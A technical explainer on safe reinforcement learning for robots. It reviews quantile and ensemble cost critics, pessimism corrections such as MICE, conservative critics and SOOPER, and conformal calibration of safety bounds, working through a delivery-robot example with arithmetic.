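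The predicted quantiles can also miss rare failures. With 25 evenly spaced levels, the highest is 0.98, so if 1% of runs end in a collision and the rest have zero cost, all 25 quantiles are zero even when they fit the observed cost returns exactly.

To measure epistemic uncertainty, engineers can train several quantile critics and compare their predictions. *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* (Li, Kooij and Spaan, 2026) presents COX-Q, an algorithm that trains five cost critics with 25 or 32 quantiles each and takes the standard deviation across the five at every quantile level. COX-Q uses this spread to explore, so it subtracts a multiple of it from the predicted cost. Operators who want to avoid danger would have to add it instead.

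The critics learn from a shared target that pools and sorts all their quantiles. COX-Q can drop the lowest quantiles to counter underestimated costs, but Li and colleagues did this only in tasks where simulated robots had to stay below a speed limit. There it dropped 5 of 125 quantiles, and the trained policies had costs near zero. In navigation tasks, where costs are rare, they found that dropping too many could slow learning, so they kept them all. COX-Q still underestimated costs early in training and broke the cost limit. The error later shrank to about zero, while the other methods stayed too cautious or unstable. Li and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle in these tasks was underestimated cost, not the way the robot explored.

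COX-Q again kept all its cost quantiles when tested on simulated driving. In 2,000 test drives per scenario, it had 99 collisions when overtaking, 12 at an intersection and 21 at a T-junction. CAL, an earlier algorithm without quantile critics, had 186, 23 and 36. A version with similar quantile critics but another way of exploring had 97, 18 and 28, so most of the improvement over CAL probably comes from the critics. That version ran out of time in 887 of the overtaking drives, which never happened with COX-Q. Each algorithm was trained only once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

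Li and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that its estimates of epistemic uncertainty may be unreliable. The five critics learn from the same pooled quantiles, which steadies their predictions where there are data but makes their updates highly correlated. As a result, the critics may agree too closely on inputs just outside the data, where their disagreement should indicate that data are missing. Li and colleagues suggest using more varied critics or adding a different fixed random function to each one.

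### Which measure suits which data

With 200 rollouts, the delivery robot's operators could fit a Gaussian process to a few measured quantities, such as deceleration as a function of speed and load. They should base its length scale on what they know about the brakes, not on the best fit to the slow runs. An ensemble is more practical if the input is a camera image or the log is much longer. The operators can add a quantile critic to either model to estimate how costs vary by chance.

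| Method | Data size | Input dimension | Kind of uncertainty | On an unobserved command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | Hundreds to a few thousand observations | Low | Epistemic, with chance as a separate term | Rises at a rate set by the kernel |
| Dynamics functions drawn from a Gaussian process | The same, plus a simulation for each draw | Low | Epistemic between functions, aleatoric within each | Depends on the kernel, and a few draws can miss a danger |
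| Ensemble, plain variance | Thousands of steps or more | High, including images | Mainly epistemic | Members can agree and be wrong |
| UNISafe's divergence | 720 to 3,000 trajectories in the robot-arm tests | High, including images | Epistemic, relative to predicted noise | Members can agree and be wrong |
| One quantile critic | Hundreds of thousands of steps in the driving tests | High | Aleatoric | Can be narrow without any data |
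| Spread between quantile critics | The same | High | Epistemic | Can be too small if the critics share targets |

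## Correcting costs that are predicted too low

When a robot carries out the command with the lowest predicted cost, the true cost is usually higher than predicted. This happens even if the predictor overestimates as often as it underestimates, because choosing the lowest prediction favors commands whose costs were underestimated.

### How a planner picks out errors

Suppose a planner compares 100 commands that all have a true cost return of 10. The prediction errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. On average, the lowest of 100 such errors is 2.5 standard deviations below zero, so the lowest predicted cost is about 5. The planner picks the command with that prediction, and the robot incurs a cost of 10.

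In general, if $\epsilon_u$ is an error with mean zero,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_u\big(Q(u)+\epsilon_u\big)\Big] \le \min_u Q(u)$$

The gap grows as the planner compares more commands. The chosen command has a predicted cost of about 6.9 with 10 commands, 3.5 with 1,000 and 2.3 with 10,000.

Large prediction errors also make the planner more likely to choose untried commands. Suppose 90 familiar commands have a true cost of 10 and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 0.5, while ten untried commands have a true cost of 12 and errors with a standard deviation of 4. A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost will choose an untried command about nine times out of ten, although all of them are worse than the familiar ones.

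A second predictor, trained on different rollouts, can check the chosen command. If its errors are independent of the first predictor's, its average prediction for that command is the true cost of 10. Taking the higher of two independent predictions for every command, and then choosing the command with the lowest result, helps less, because the chosen command still has a predicted cost of only about 7.2. Neither method works at 1.4 m/s if both predictors learned from slow runs and make the same mistake.

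### How training spreads the error

The training target of a cost critic uses the policy's next command, not the one with the lowest predicted cost. But Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025) explain in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* that the policy itself learns to select commands with a low predicted cost. Training moves it towards them whenever it exceeds the cost limit, and some of those predictions are too low.

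The Bellman equation then carries the errors back to earlier steps. If selection makes the prediction for each next command too low by $b$, the error $k$ steps earlier is

$$b\,(\gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots + \gamma^k)$$

With $b = 0.05$ and $\gamma = 0.99$, the prediction is 3.1 too low after 100 steps, and the error approaches 4.95 as the run gets longer.

Gao and colleagues measured this bias in two standard algorithms, constrained policy optimization and PID-Lagrangian, which adjusts a penalty on cost according to how far the policy's cost is from its limit. They compared the critics' predictions with average costs over 1,000 episodes. In several simulated tasks, the predictions stayed well below the true costs during training.

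When the predicted cost of a command is too low, a robot that is still learning can discover the error by trying the command and having an accident, but a critic trained on a fixed log never gets this correction.

### Raising costs outside the data

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, trained a critic to overestimate the probability of failure. At each update it solves

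$$\min_Q\ \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}[Q(s,u)] - \mathbb{E}_{u\sim\pi}[Q(s,u)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\Big[\big(Q(s,u)-y\big)^2\Big]$$

where $y$ is the usual Bellman target. The first part lowers predictions for logged commands and raises them for commands that the current policy $\pi$ would choose. If the critic stores a separate number for each state and command, the solution is

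$$Q(s,u) = y + \alpha\left(\frac{\pi(u\mid s)}{\mu(u\mid s)} - 1\right)$$

where $\mu(u\mid s)$ is the command's share of the log in that state. Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.1. If the policy chooses a sharp left 40% of the time and the log contains it 10% of the time, its predicted failure probability rises by 0.3. With the shares reversed, it falls by 0.075, so the method can underestimate the danger of a common logged command. Averaged over the policy's commands, however, the change is never negative. For a command that the log lacks, $\mu$ is zero and the formula has no finite value, so the size of the increase depends on the network and the length of training.

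Before each step, the robot draws up to 100 commands from its policy and carries out the one with the lowest predicted risk. This is the same kind of selection as in the example with 100 commands, so it offsets some of the added caution.

Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the failure probability of each updated policy is at most

$$\chi + \zeta + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{1-\gamma} - \Delta\right)$$

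Here $\chi$ is the permitted failure probability, $\zeta$ is the sampling error, and $\Delta$ is the critic's average overestimate of how much a command adds to the risk. The fraction inside the brackets accounts for the change in policy, where $\delta$ limits the size of the change and $\epsilon_C$ is the largest average effect on risk in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.01$, the fraction is 0.14, which adds 14 to the bound, although a probability can't exceed 1. $\Delta$ would have to be 0.14 to cancel the fraction.

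Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested the method in five simulated tasks, in which robots crossed mazes with traps, pushed blocks or walked on four legs. It reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task rewards. But the robots still failed quite often early in training, even when the permitted failure probability was zero. They attribute this to the critic's large errors at that stage. The failure rate fell below the chosen limit after about 500 episodes of 500 steps each, about four times as many steps as the delivery robot's whole log contains.

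### Corrections for a fixed log

The simplest correction for a fixed log adds a multiple of the ensemble's spread $s$ to its average prediction:

$$\tilde Q(s,u) = \bar Q(s,u) + \beta\, s(s,u)$$

If all 100 commands have the same spread of 2, a $\beta$ of 2.5 raises the chosen command's predicted cost from 5 to the correct 10, but the planner chooses the same command. In the example with 90 familiar and 10 untried commands, the spreads differ, so the correction also changes which command the planner chooses. With $\beta = 2$, the lowest corrected prediction averages about 9.8 among the familiar commands and 13.8 among the untried ones.

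Another approach raises costs for artificial examples of risky commands. Tao, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Feasibility-Aware Pessimistic Estimation*, train a generative model on the log, have it produce new commands and alter some of them. A classifier then picks out those that look unsafe or unlike the data, and the method raises their predicted cost and lowers their predicted reward. The safety labels come from the largest discounted cost in the next $H$ steps:

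$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_{0\le t<H}\gamma^t c(s_t,u_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a collision 20 steps away gives a score of 0.82, so the classifier can learn to recognize a dangerous state well before contact. The delivery robot's log contains no collision with the low box, so this classifier could flag 1.4 m/s only because that speed is unfamiliar.

Guo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization*, combine a pessimistic cost critic with a policy that stays close to the one that produced the log. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two policies, a measure of how much their choices differ, is at most $\epsilon$ in both directions, the new policy's expected cost exceeds the old one's by at most

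$$\frac{(c_{\max}+\gamma A)\sqrt{2\epsilon}}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $c_{\max}$ is the highest cost of a step and $A$ is the largest average cost disadvantage of the old policy's commands in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $c_{\max} = 1$ and $A = 0$, limiting the extra cost to one step of contact requires an $\epsilon$ of five billionths. If the old policy never commands 1.4 m/s and the new one does, the divergence is infinite. The bound therefore supports small changes to a policy but not a new speed.

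Engineers can also train a critic without using its predictions for untried commands. V-OCBF, a 2025 method that learns a safety filter from logged data, does this with expectile regression, which weights errors in one direction more heavily. Suppose half the logged commands at a doorway have an expected cost of 0 and the other half 10. If predictions that are too high count nine times as much as those that are too low, the fitted value is 1, close to the cost of the better commands. But if a single command costs 0 or 10 with equal probability, the same fit also gives 1, although the true expected cost is 5. Engineers therefore have to average over chance before they fit the expectile. This approach keeps errors in the predicted cost of driving at 1.4 m/s out of the training targets, but it doesn't give operators an estimate of that cost.

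### Remembering dangerous states

Gao and colleagues add cost near places where something has already gone wrong. Their method, MICE, stores recent states with a positive cost, compresses them and compares each new state with the ten most similar ones in memory. The extra cost is

$$c^I = \sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{10}\frac{\xi}{l_i^2+\xi}}, \qquad \xi = 0.001$$

where $l_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th stored state. If all ten distances are zero, the extra cost is 3.2 before rescaling. It falls to 0.95 at a distance of 0.1 and 0.2 at a distance of 0.5. The critic then learns from the target

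$$c + \beta c^I + \gamma\,Q(s',u')$$

Too much extra cost would make the robot overcautious, so MICE raises $\beta$ when the critic's predictions are below the costs observed in recent runs and lowers it when they are above. MICE also multiplies the extra cost by $\gamma^n$ at update $n$, so that it disappears over time. Gao and colleagues need this decay to prove that the critic converges to the true optimal cost. The proof also assumes a finite number of states and that the robot tries every command in every state infinitely often, including the dangerous ones.

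The tests covered four navigation tasks and four running tasks with a speed limit, each trained for ten million steps and repeated six times. MICE violated the limits much less than the algorithms it was based on, with similar or better rewards. In the running tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. The critic's bias approached zero. Using the higher prediction from two cost critics also reduced the bias but didn't remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute the remaining error to correlation between the two networks, though in the example with 100 commands some of the error remains even when the critics are independent.

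They also replaced the extra cost with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The policies earned less reward, and they violated the limit more often with 5 than with 3. A constant raises the cost of every state equally, so it probably gives the policy little information about which states to avoid.

The memory contains only past dangers, which is a weakness when a command is untried. The extra cost also depends only on the state, so it is the same for commands of 1.0 and 1.4 m/s in the same place. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data when unsafe trials are too expensive, but the delivery robot has only about four rollouts with a contact, all at low speed.

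### When pessimism blocks safe commands

Pessimism can make safe but unfamiliar commands look dangerous. *Safe But Not Sorry* (Bethell, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2025) argues that a conservative critic inflates costs over large areas and blurs the boundary between unsafe and merely uncertain commands. A policy learns from differences in predicted cost, so if nearly every command has a high predicted cost, the policy gets little guidance on how to become safer.

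Their alternative, the Uncertain Safety Critic, varies the amount of pessimism. Let $g$ be the gradient of a prediction with respect to the network's parameters and $g_i$ the same gradient for each sample in a training batch. The uncertainty is

$$u = g^\top\Big(\sum_i g_i g_i^\top + \delta I\Big)^{-1}g$$

where $\delta$ is a small constant. If 100 samples share the same gradient of length 1, $u$ is about 0.01 for each of them. For a sample unlike any other in the batch, it is close to 1. The weight on the conservative penalty is $\ln(1+u)$, which gives 0.01 and 0.69 in these cases, and it doubles if the predicted cost is above the batch average.

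According to its description, the penalty discourages the critic from predicting lower costs for random alternatives than for the logged command. But the printed formula has the opposite sign, so minimising it would lower the predicted costs of those alternatives. Either the formula is misprinted or the method differs from its description.

After each update, the method also moves the critic's predictions for the most uncertain samples towards the average cost of their nearest neighbours. This smooths the predictions where data is sparse, but it could hide a rare danger. If the delivery robot had made one run at 1.4 m/s and hit a box, that run's nearest neighbours would be slower runs without a collision, and the adjustment would lower its predicted cost.

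Bethell and colleagues report about 40% fewer safety violations and about 83% less error in the cost gradient. The first figure is relative to DDPG, a standard algorithm with no safety mechanism, on one task in which a simulated car has to press the correct button. The method's average cost per episode was 6.0, 37% lower than DDPG's 9.5. A plain safety critic also averaged 6.0 and the conservative critic 5.6, both with lower rewards.

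The second figure compares the method with a plain critic and a conservative critic on a task in which the car drives to a goal among 20 hazards. The gradient error was 0.58 for the plain critic and 0.10 for the method. The conservative critic's error was 1.95, which supports the objection about lost guidance. However, the conservative critic was the best of the three at separating hazardous from safe regions, so the claim about a blurred boundary has only partial support.

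Bethell and colleagues then ran each trained policy ten times. The table gives the average cost per episode and the share of runs that completed the task, if that share was below 100%.

| Task | Cost limit | Plain critic | Conservative critic | Uncertain Safety Critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car to goal, 9 hazards | 1 | 4.8 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Car to goal, 20 hazards | 5 | 31.2 | 27.0 | 20.3 |
| Car to button, 8 hazards | 5 | 0 (50%) | 7.9 (70%) | 15.9 |
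| Car to button, 14 hazards | 5 | 0 (0%) | 14.1 (80%) | 13.6 |
| Robot arm reaching | 5 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Running below a speed limit | 0.1 | 0.5 | 16.0 | 0.2 |

The new critic kept the robots useful, but it exceeded the cost limit in four of the six tasks. On the easier button task, its cost was twice the conservative critic's, although costs varied so much that ten runs are too few to confirm the difference. The plain critic incurred no cost in the button tasks, but it failed to press the button in at least half of the runs.

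For the delivery robot, the main problem is that the method bases the weight on uncertainty about the logged command, not about the alternatives. Nearly all the logged steps are slow and familiar, so they would get small weights, and the critic would add little pessimism at 1.4 m/s.

### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, start from a policy that is already cautious. They call it the prior policy, and it can come from a simulator or a log. Their method, SOOPER, lets a new policy propose each command and asks what would happen if the robot carried out that command and then followed the prior policy. The pessimistic cost is

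$$Q(s,u) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big(c(s_t,u_t)+\lambda\,\|\sigma(s_t,u_t)\|\big)\right]$$

where $\sigma$ is the spread of an ensemble of dynamics models. The robot carries out the proposed command only if the cost so far plus $\gamma^t Q$ is below the limit $d$. Otherwise the prior policy chooses the command.

Suppose the cost limit is 5, the robot has already incurred a cost of 2, and we ignore the discount. If the predicted remaining cost is 1.5 and the uncertainty adds 2, the total is 5.5, so the prior policy takes over. If more rollouts reduce the uncertainty term to 0.5, the total is 4 and the robot can carry out the command. Only the first command comes from the new policy, so the prediction depends much less on untried behaviour than an estimate of the whole new policy would.

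Wendl and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode with high probability. They assume that the prior policy is safe, that the model's error limits are valid, and that

$$\lambda = \bar C\,\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac{(1+\sqrt{n})\,\beta}{\sigma_\omega}$$

Here $n$ is the number of state variables, $\beta$ is the width of the model's confidence band, and $\sigma_\omega$ is the standard deviation of the system's noise. $\bar C$ is the larger of the highest cost per step and the largest value of the kernel. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $n = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma_\omega = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. Even a model uncertainty of 0.001 would add about 6 to the cost of every step, so the robot would almost always follow the prior policy.

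The new policy trains on imagined runs that end as soon as the prior policy would take over. It then receives a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn, so it learns to avoid triggering a takeover unless that is the better option. It also gets a bonus proportional to the uncertainty $\|\sigma\|$. Uncertainty therefore raises both a command's predicted cost in the safety check and its reward during planning, so the robot explores unfamiliar commands that still pass the check.

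Wendl and colleagues tested the method on a real race car, of the kind that Vignola and colleagues used, which had to drive around three tyres. They first used a prior policy from a simple simulator. Over five repetitions, the car met its cost limit throughout and earned about twice the prior policy's reward after training. In a second test, they trained the prior policy on 25,000 recorded real steps, or about ten minutes of driving, and the car again improved while meeting the limit. The delivery robot's log had more than twice as many steps, but the race car's recordings came from the simulator-trained policy, so the team already had a reasonable way to drive the car.

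One experiment varied pessimism and exploration separately in a simulated task, swinging up a pole on a cart. More pessimism (a larger $\lambda$) made the policy meet its limit more reliably but modestly reduced its reward. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best. If the bonus was too small, the robot failed to expand the range of commands it could use safely, and if it was too large, the robot spent too many episodes exploring.

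### How much pessimism to add

The right correction depends partly on how many commands the planner compares. If the prediction errors are independent and the spread is accurate, correcting the selection effect takes about 2.5 standard deviations for 100 commands, 3.2 for 1,000 and 3.9 for 10,000. Similar commands usually share part of their error, so a planner comparing speeds such as 1.00 and 1.01 m/s needs a smaller correction.

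The choice of $\beta$ also depends on how many useful commands the operators are willing to reject. Suppose they accept a command if its predicted cost plus $\beta$ standard deviations is at most 8, and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 2. The true cost is 4 for a safe command and 12 for a dangerous one.

| $\beta$ | Chance of accepting the safe command | Chance of accepting one dangerous command | Chance of accepting at least one of 100 dangerous commands |
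|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 2.3% | 90% |
| 1 | 84% | 0.13% | 13% |
| 2 | 50% | 0.003% | 0.3% |
| 3 | 16% | 0.00003% | 0.003% |

If a collision only scratches a bumper, the operators might choose $\beta = 1$. If it could injure someone, they might choose 2 or 3 and accept that the robot will refuse many safe commands. More data ease the trade-off. If new rollouts halve the errors, a robot using $\beta = 2$ accepts the safe command 98% of the time and a dangerous one about once in a billion times.

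A tighter error bound can allow less pessimism without new data. In *Improved Regret Bound for Safe Reinforcement Learning via Tighter Cost Pessimism*, Yu, Lee and colleagues derive such a bound from the fact that the variances of the individual steps must add up to the variance of the total, so the worst case cannot occur at every step at once. The tighter bound also lowers the guaranteed limit on the reward lost during learning.

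The correction fails if the spread is too small. If the true errors have a standard deviation of 2 but the ensemble's spread is 0.5, then with $\beta = 2$ the chance of accepting at least one of the 100 dangerous commands is 46%, not 0.3%. Raising $\beta$ for every command is a poor remedy. The five critics' predictions at 1.4 m/s were low and close together, so correcting them would take a $\beta$ of about 40, which would also add 0.8 to the predicted collision probability of a familiar command with a spread of 0.02. The operators would do better to give speeds outside the log a high default cost and lower it only when trials at gradually increasing speeds justify it.

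## Calibrating and testing a predictor on held-out rollouts

Before relying on a predicted cost, operators should check the predictor against two sets of rollouts it hasn't learned from. They use the calibration set to choose the safety margin or alarm threshold, and the test set, only once at the end, to measure how well the finished predictor works. Neither set is much use if it nearly duplicates the training data.

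### Splitting by rollout and by command

Assigning each of the 60,000 logged steps to the training or test set at random is the easiest split, but a predictor could then score well by copying the label of the most similar training step. The steps are only 0.1 seconds apart, so at 1.0 m/s the robot moves 10 cm between them. If a fifth of the steps go into the test set, 96% of those test steps have at least one immediate neighbour in the training set.

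The distortion is worst for failures. With the label "contact within 25 steps", the log's 100 unsafe steps form only four unbroken stretches, one before each collision. A random split puts about 20 of these steps in the test set and 80 in the training set, so the predictor is tested on the same four collisions it was trained on.

Data from outside robotics show how large the effect can be. In *Methodological Pitfalls in Predicting Ship Turnaround Time at Brazilian Ports* (2026), a random forest explained 82% of the variance when single rows were split at random, but only 20% when all rows from one port call were kept together. *Accountable and uncertainty-aware evaluation of sensor-based AI under distribution shift* (2026) examines windows of 700 sensor readings, so two windows that start one reading apart share 99.86% of their content. Under a random split, increasing the spacing between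 window starts from 2 readings to 100 lowered the measured precision by a median of 0.256, although part of that drop comes from having fewer training windows.

The remedy is to put each rollout entirely into one set. *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence* (2026) applies this rule to number sequences. If it has to divide a sequence, it cuts at a single point, so the two sets overlap only there. Rollouts that share a cause should also go in the same set. If all four contacts happened at one corner, a test set with two of them provides little evidence about other corners.

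If the operators randomly split their 200 rollouts, which include only four failures, into 120 for training, 40 for calibration and 40 for testing, there is a 41% chance that the test set contains no failures. They can rotate the sets so that every rollout is in the test set once, but they still have only four failures to test on.

Splitting by rollout tests the predictor on new runs at familiar speeds. To imitate an untried command, the operators must hold out a whole range of commands. For example, they could train on runs up to 0.6 m/s and test at 0.8 and 1.0 m/s. If the error rises steeply with distance from the training speeds, they have good reason to distrust the prediction for 1.4 m/s. A small error is a weaker reason to trust it, because these tests would not detect brakes that fade only above 1.2 m/s.

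### Split conformal prediction

Suppose the operators have $n$ calibration rollouts and want an upper bound on the cost return that fails at most a share $\alpha$ of the time. Split conformal prediction gives one for any predictor $\hat Q$. At the start of each rollout, they record how far the actual cost return exceeded the prediction:

$$S_i = G_i - \hat Q(s_i,u_i)$$

They sort these scores from lowest to highest and add the one at position $r$ to every new prediction:

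$$U(s,u) = \hat Q(s,u) + S_{(r)}, \qquad r = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

The cost return of a new rollout then stays at or below $U$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. This requires the calibration rollouts and the new one to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally likely. Independent runs of the same policy under the same conditions are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks. The bound holds even if the predictor is inaccurate, but a poor predictor produces larger scores and therefore a looser bound.

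For 30 rollouts and a 5% error rate, $r = \lceil 31\times0.95\rceil = 30$, so the operators add the largest score to the prediction. If the prediction is 1.5 steps of contact and the largest score is 2.5, the bound is 4. The probability that a new score exceeds all 30 is at most 1/31, or 3.2%. With fewer than 19 rollouts, $r$ is larger than $n$, so there is no finite bound.

That 3.2% is an average over all the calibration sets the operators might have collected, but they have only one. If the scores vary continuously, the chance that the bound covers less than 90% of new runs is $0.9^{30}$, or about 4%, because all 30 scores would have to come from the lowest 90% of the distribution. The chance that it covers less than 95% is 21%. To be 95% confident of at least 95% coverage, the operators need 59 rollouts, by the same arithmetic as the zero-failure bound.

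Each rollout should contribute one score, which is how UNISafe calibrates its threshold. Scoring all 300 steps in each of 30 rollouts would give 9,000 scores from only 30 independent runs.

A bound calibrated on all runs can also fail on the runs that matter. Suppose 2% of runs include a collision and the predictor outputs zero for every command. More than half of all calibration sets of 30 runs contain no collision, and for those sets the largest score is zero, which makes the bound zero. That bound holds for 98% of new runs, above the guaranteed 95%, but it fails for every run with a collision.

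### Calibrating on unsafe cases only

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, avoid this by calibrating a warning system only on cases that turned out unsafe. They want to limit its false-negative rate, the share of unsafe cases that get no warning. Each case has a predicted safety score $g$, which is higher for cases that look safer. Given $m$ unsafe examples and no ties, the system warns about a new case if

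$$\frac{\#\{i : g_i < g_{\text{new}}\}+1}{m+1} \le 1-\epsilon_0$$

The false-negative rate is then at most $\epsilon_0 + 1/(m+1)$ if each new unsafe case is exchangeable with the $m$ unsafe examples. With 30 examples and a target of 5%, $\epsilon_0$ is 0.018, so the system warns unless the new case looks safer than all 30.

A target rate of $\epsilon$ requires more than $1/\epsilon - 1$ unsafe examples, so a 5% rate requires more than 19. Otherwise, the system has to warn every time. Luo and colleagues recommend about one and a half times the minimum, or roughly 30 for a 5% rate, to keep false alarms low. The delivery robot's four contacts are too few for a target rate of 20% or lower. At one contact in 50 runs, collecting 30 unsafe examples would take about 1,500 rollouts. The operators could provoke extra failures, since the share of safe cases in the data doesn't affect the guarantee,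 but these failures would have to resemble those that occur in normal use.

Setting the threshold at the safest-looking of 59 unsafe examples guarantees a 5% rate with 95% confidence, by the same calculation as for the cost bound. About 30 examples are enough if the rate only has to hold on average over calibration sets. Luo and colleagues overstate this saving by comparing against a conventional guarantee that takes a number of examples proportional to $1/\epsilon^2$. With Hoeffding's inequality, that is about 600 for the same rate and confidence.

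Missed warnings can also come in clusters. This may not matter to a driver who meets one dangerous situation in years, but it would matter a lot to a company with a thousand robots if one wet morning caused all the misses.

Luo and colleagues tested a driver warning system on two sets of real driving data, with 50 to 70 unsafe training examples in the first and about 50 in the second. They took one trajectory from each driving scene to make the examples exchangeable. The false-negative rate stayed within the bound, and in the first dataset the system gave false alarms in well under 1% of safe cases. In a test on robotic grasping of synthetic objects, a 5% target gave a false-negative rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 11%. With a 10% target, the false-negative rate was 10% and the false-positive rate was 4%.

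These are averages over 100 random splits. At a setting of 6%, the variance between splits was 0.0014, which Luo and colleagues describe as very low. That is a standard deviation of 3.7 percentage points, so a single team's system could easily miss twice as many unsafe cases as the average. Luo and colleagues also shuffled the driving data before each split, which makes the training and test cases exchangeable. The experiments therefore confirm the theorem but don't show how well the warnings work on a new road or with a new driver.

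### When a planner chooses the command

A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost breaks exchangeability. In the earlier example, 100 commands each have a true cost of 10, and their prediction errors are independent with a standard deviation of 2. If the operators calibrate on a large set of randomly chosen commands, they get a margin of about 3.3, which covers 95% of commands. But because the true costs are equal, the planner picks the command whose cost is most underestimated. The margin is large enough for that command only if it is large enough for all 100, which has a probability of $0.95^{100}$, or 0.6%.

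The operators can fix this by letting the planner choose the command in each calibration rollout, then carrying it out and recording the score. The margin doubles to about 6.6, and the guarantee holds again for that planner. It no longer holds if they give the planner more commands to compare, retrain the predictor or raise the speed limit.

Changing the policy has the same effect. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) points out that a conformal threshold is valid only for the policy that produced the calibration data. This leads to a circular problem, because operators calibrate in order to improve the policy, and improving it invalidates the calibration. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025) handles it by enlarging the margin before each update:

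$$r_{j+1} = q_j + M_{j+1}$$

Here $q_j$ is the calibrated margin for the current policy, and $M_{j+1}$ limits how much the change of policy can increase a score.

For the delivery robot, the score could be the stopping distance. Suppose calibration at 1.0 m/s gives a limit of 0.55 m. If the brakes don't fade, stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so an update to 1.1 m/s needs an $M$ of 0.12 m and gives a limit of 0.67 m. An update to 1.4 m/s needs an $M$ of 0.53 m and gives a limit of 1.08 m, which exceeds the sensors' 0.8 m range. The reliability of both values of $M$ depends on how well the square-of-speed formula describes the robot's braking.

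### Reweighting and adaptive conformal prediction

If the operators know how the distribution of commands will change, they can reweight the calibration scores. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues described this method in 2019. Let $w_i$ be the importance weight of calibration case $i$, the ratio of its new probability to its old one, and $w_{\text{new}}$ the weight of the new case. Each score gets the share

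$$p_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j + w_{\text{new}}}$$

and the margin is the lowest score at which the shares, added from the bottom up, reach $1-\alpha$. The new case keeps its own share, which counts as an infinite score because its cost is unknown.

Suppose the new policy uses a command three times as often as the log does, and the 30 calibration weights add up to 30. The new case then has 3/33, or 9%, of the total weight. The calibration scores have the other 91%, which is less than the 95% needed for a finite bound at the 5% level. About 57 calibration rollouts would be enough to get one. A speed that the log lacks has infinite weight, so no number of rollouts helps. Reweighting restores the original guarantee when the weights are right and the cost of each command in each state follows the same distribution as before.

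Adaptive conformal prediction needs no weights. It changes the error level after every outcome:

$$\alpha_{k+1} = \alpha_k + \delta(\alpha - e_k)$$

Here $e_k$ is 1 if the bound failed at step $k$ and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target rate, and $\delta$ sets the speed of adjustment. A failure lowers $\alpha_k$, which raises the next bound. Adding up the rule over $K$ steps gives

$$\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^K e_k - \alpha = \frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{K+1}}{\delta K}$$

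If the bound becomes infinite whenever $\alpha_k$ is zero or less, $\alpha_k$ can never fall below $-\delta$. With $\alpha_1 = \alpha = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, there can be at most $0.05K + 6$ failures in $K$ steps, or 21 in a 300-step run. This limit holds regardless of the order of the situations or how much the policy changes.

This guarantee applies to the long-run average. The bound can still fail at the first untried command, and a collision there would count as only one failure among many steps. The method also needs each outcome soon after the prediction. The error in the next position is known soon enough, but a cost return over 300 steps is known only when the run ends.

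Zhou, Zhang and Luo (2025), in *Computationally and Sample Efficient Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Adaptive Conformal Prediction*, use the method to keep a system safe while it learns its own dynamics. Let $h$ be a safety margin that is positive in safe states. A planner proposes a command, and a filter changes it as little as possible so that

$$h(\hat s') - (1-\gamma)\,h(s) - S_{(r)} \ge 0$$

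where $\hat s'$ is the predicted next state, $\gamma$ (here not a discount) limits how fast the margin may shrink, and $S_{(r)}$ comes from errors in earlier steps. In two simulated tasks, a mobile robot passing an obstacle and an inverted pendulum, the system left the safe set when it used the planner alone or a filter without $S_{(r)}$. With the conformal term, it stayed safe throughout ten repetitions of 50 episodes, and it did so with each of three models of the dynamics.

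The adaptive rule does not support the theorem's guarantee that the safety condition holds with probability $1-\alpha$ at each step, because the rule controls only the average over many steps. Even a 95% probability per step would allow about 15 failures of the condition in a 300-step episode. The experiments went better than that, perhaps because the filter leaves some margin and a single failure doesn't necessarily mean a collision. The system also started with a safe dataset and a known approximate model, so it didn't have to explore without prior information.

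| Method | What the operators must know | What it promises | With no data at 1.4 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split conformal prediction | That policy and conditions stay the same | Coverage of at least $1-\alpha$, on average over calibration sets | Nothing |
| Enlarged margin | A limit on how much the policy change raises the scores | The same for the next policy, with high probability | As much as that limit is worth |
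| Reweighting | How much more likely each case becomes | The same under the new distribution | An infinite bound |
| Adaptive conformal prediction | Each outcome, soon after the prediction | A share of failures close to $\alpha$ in the long run | A correction after the first failures |

### What to measure in the test

The test results should include both the false-negative rate and the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe cases that the predictor calls unsafe. A predictor that calls every case unsafe has a false-negative rate of zero but a false-positive rate of 100%. Readers also have to check which class a paper calls positive, because Mao and colleagues use the two terms the other way round.

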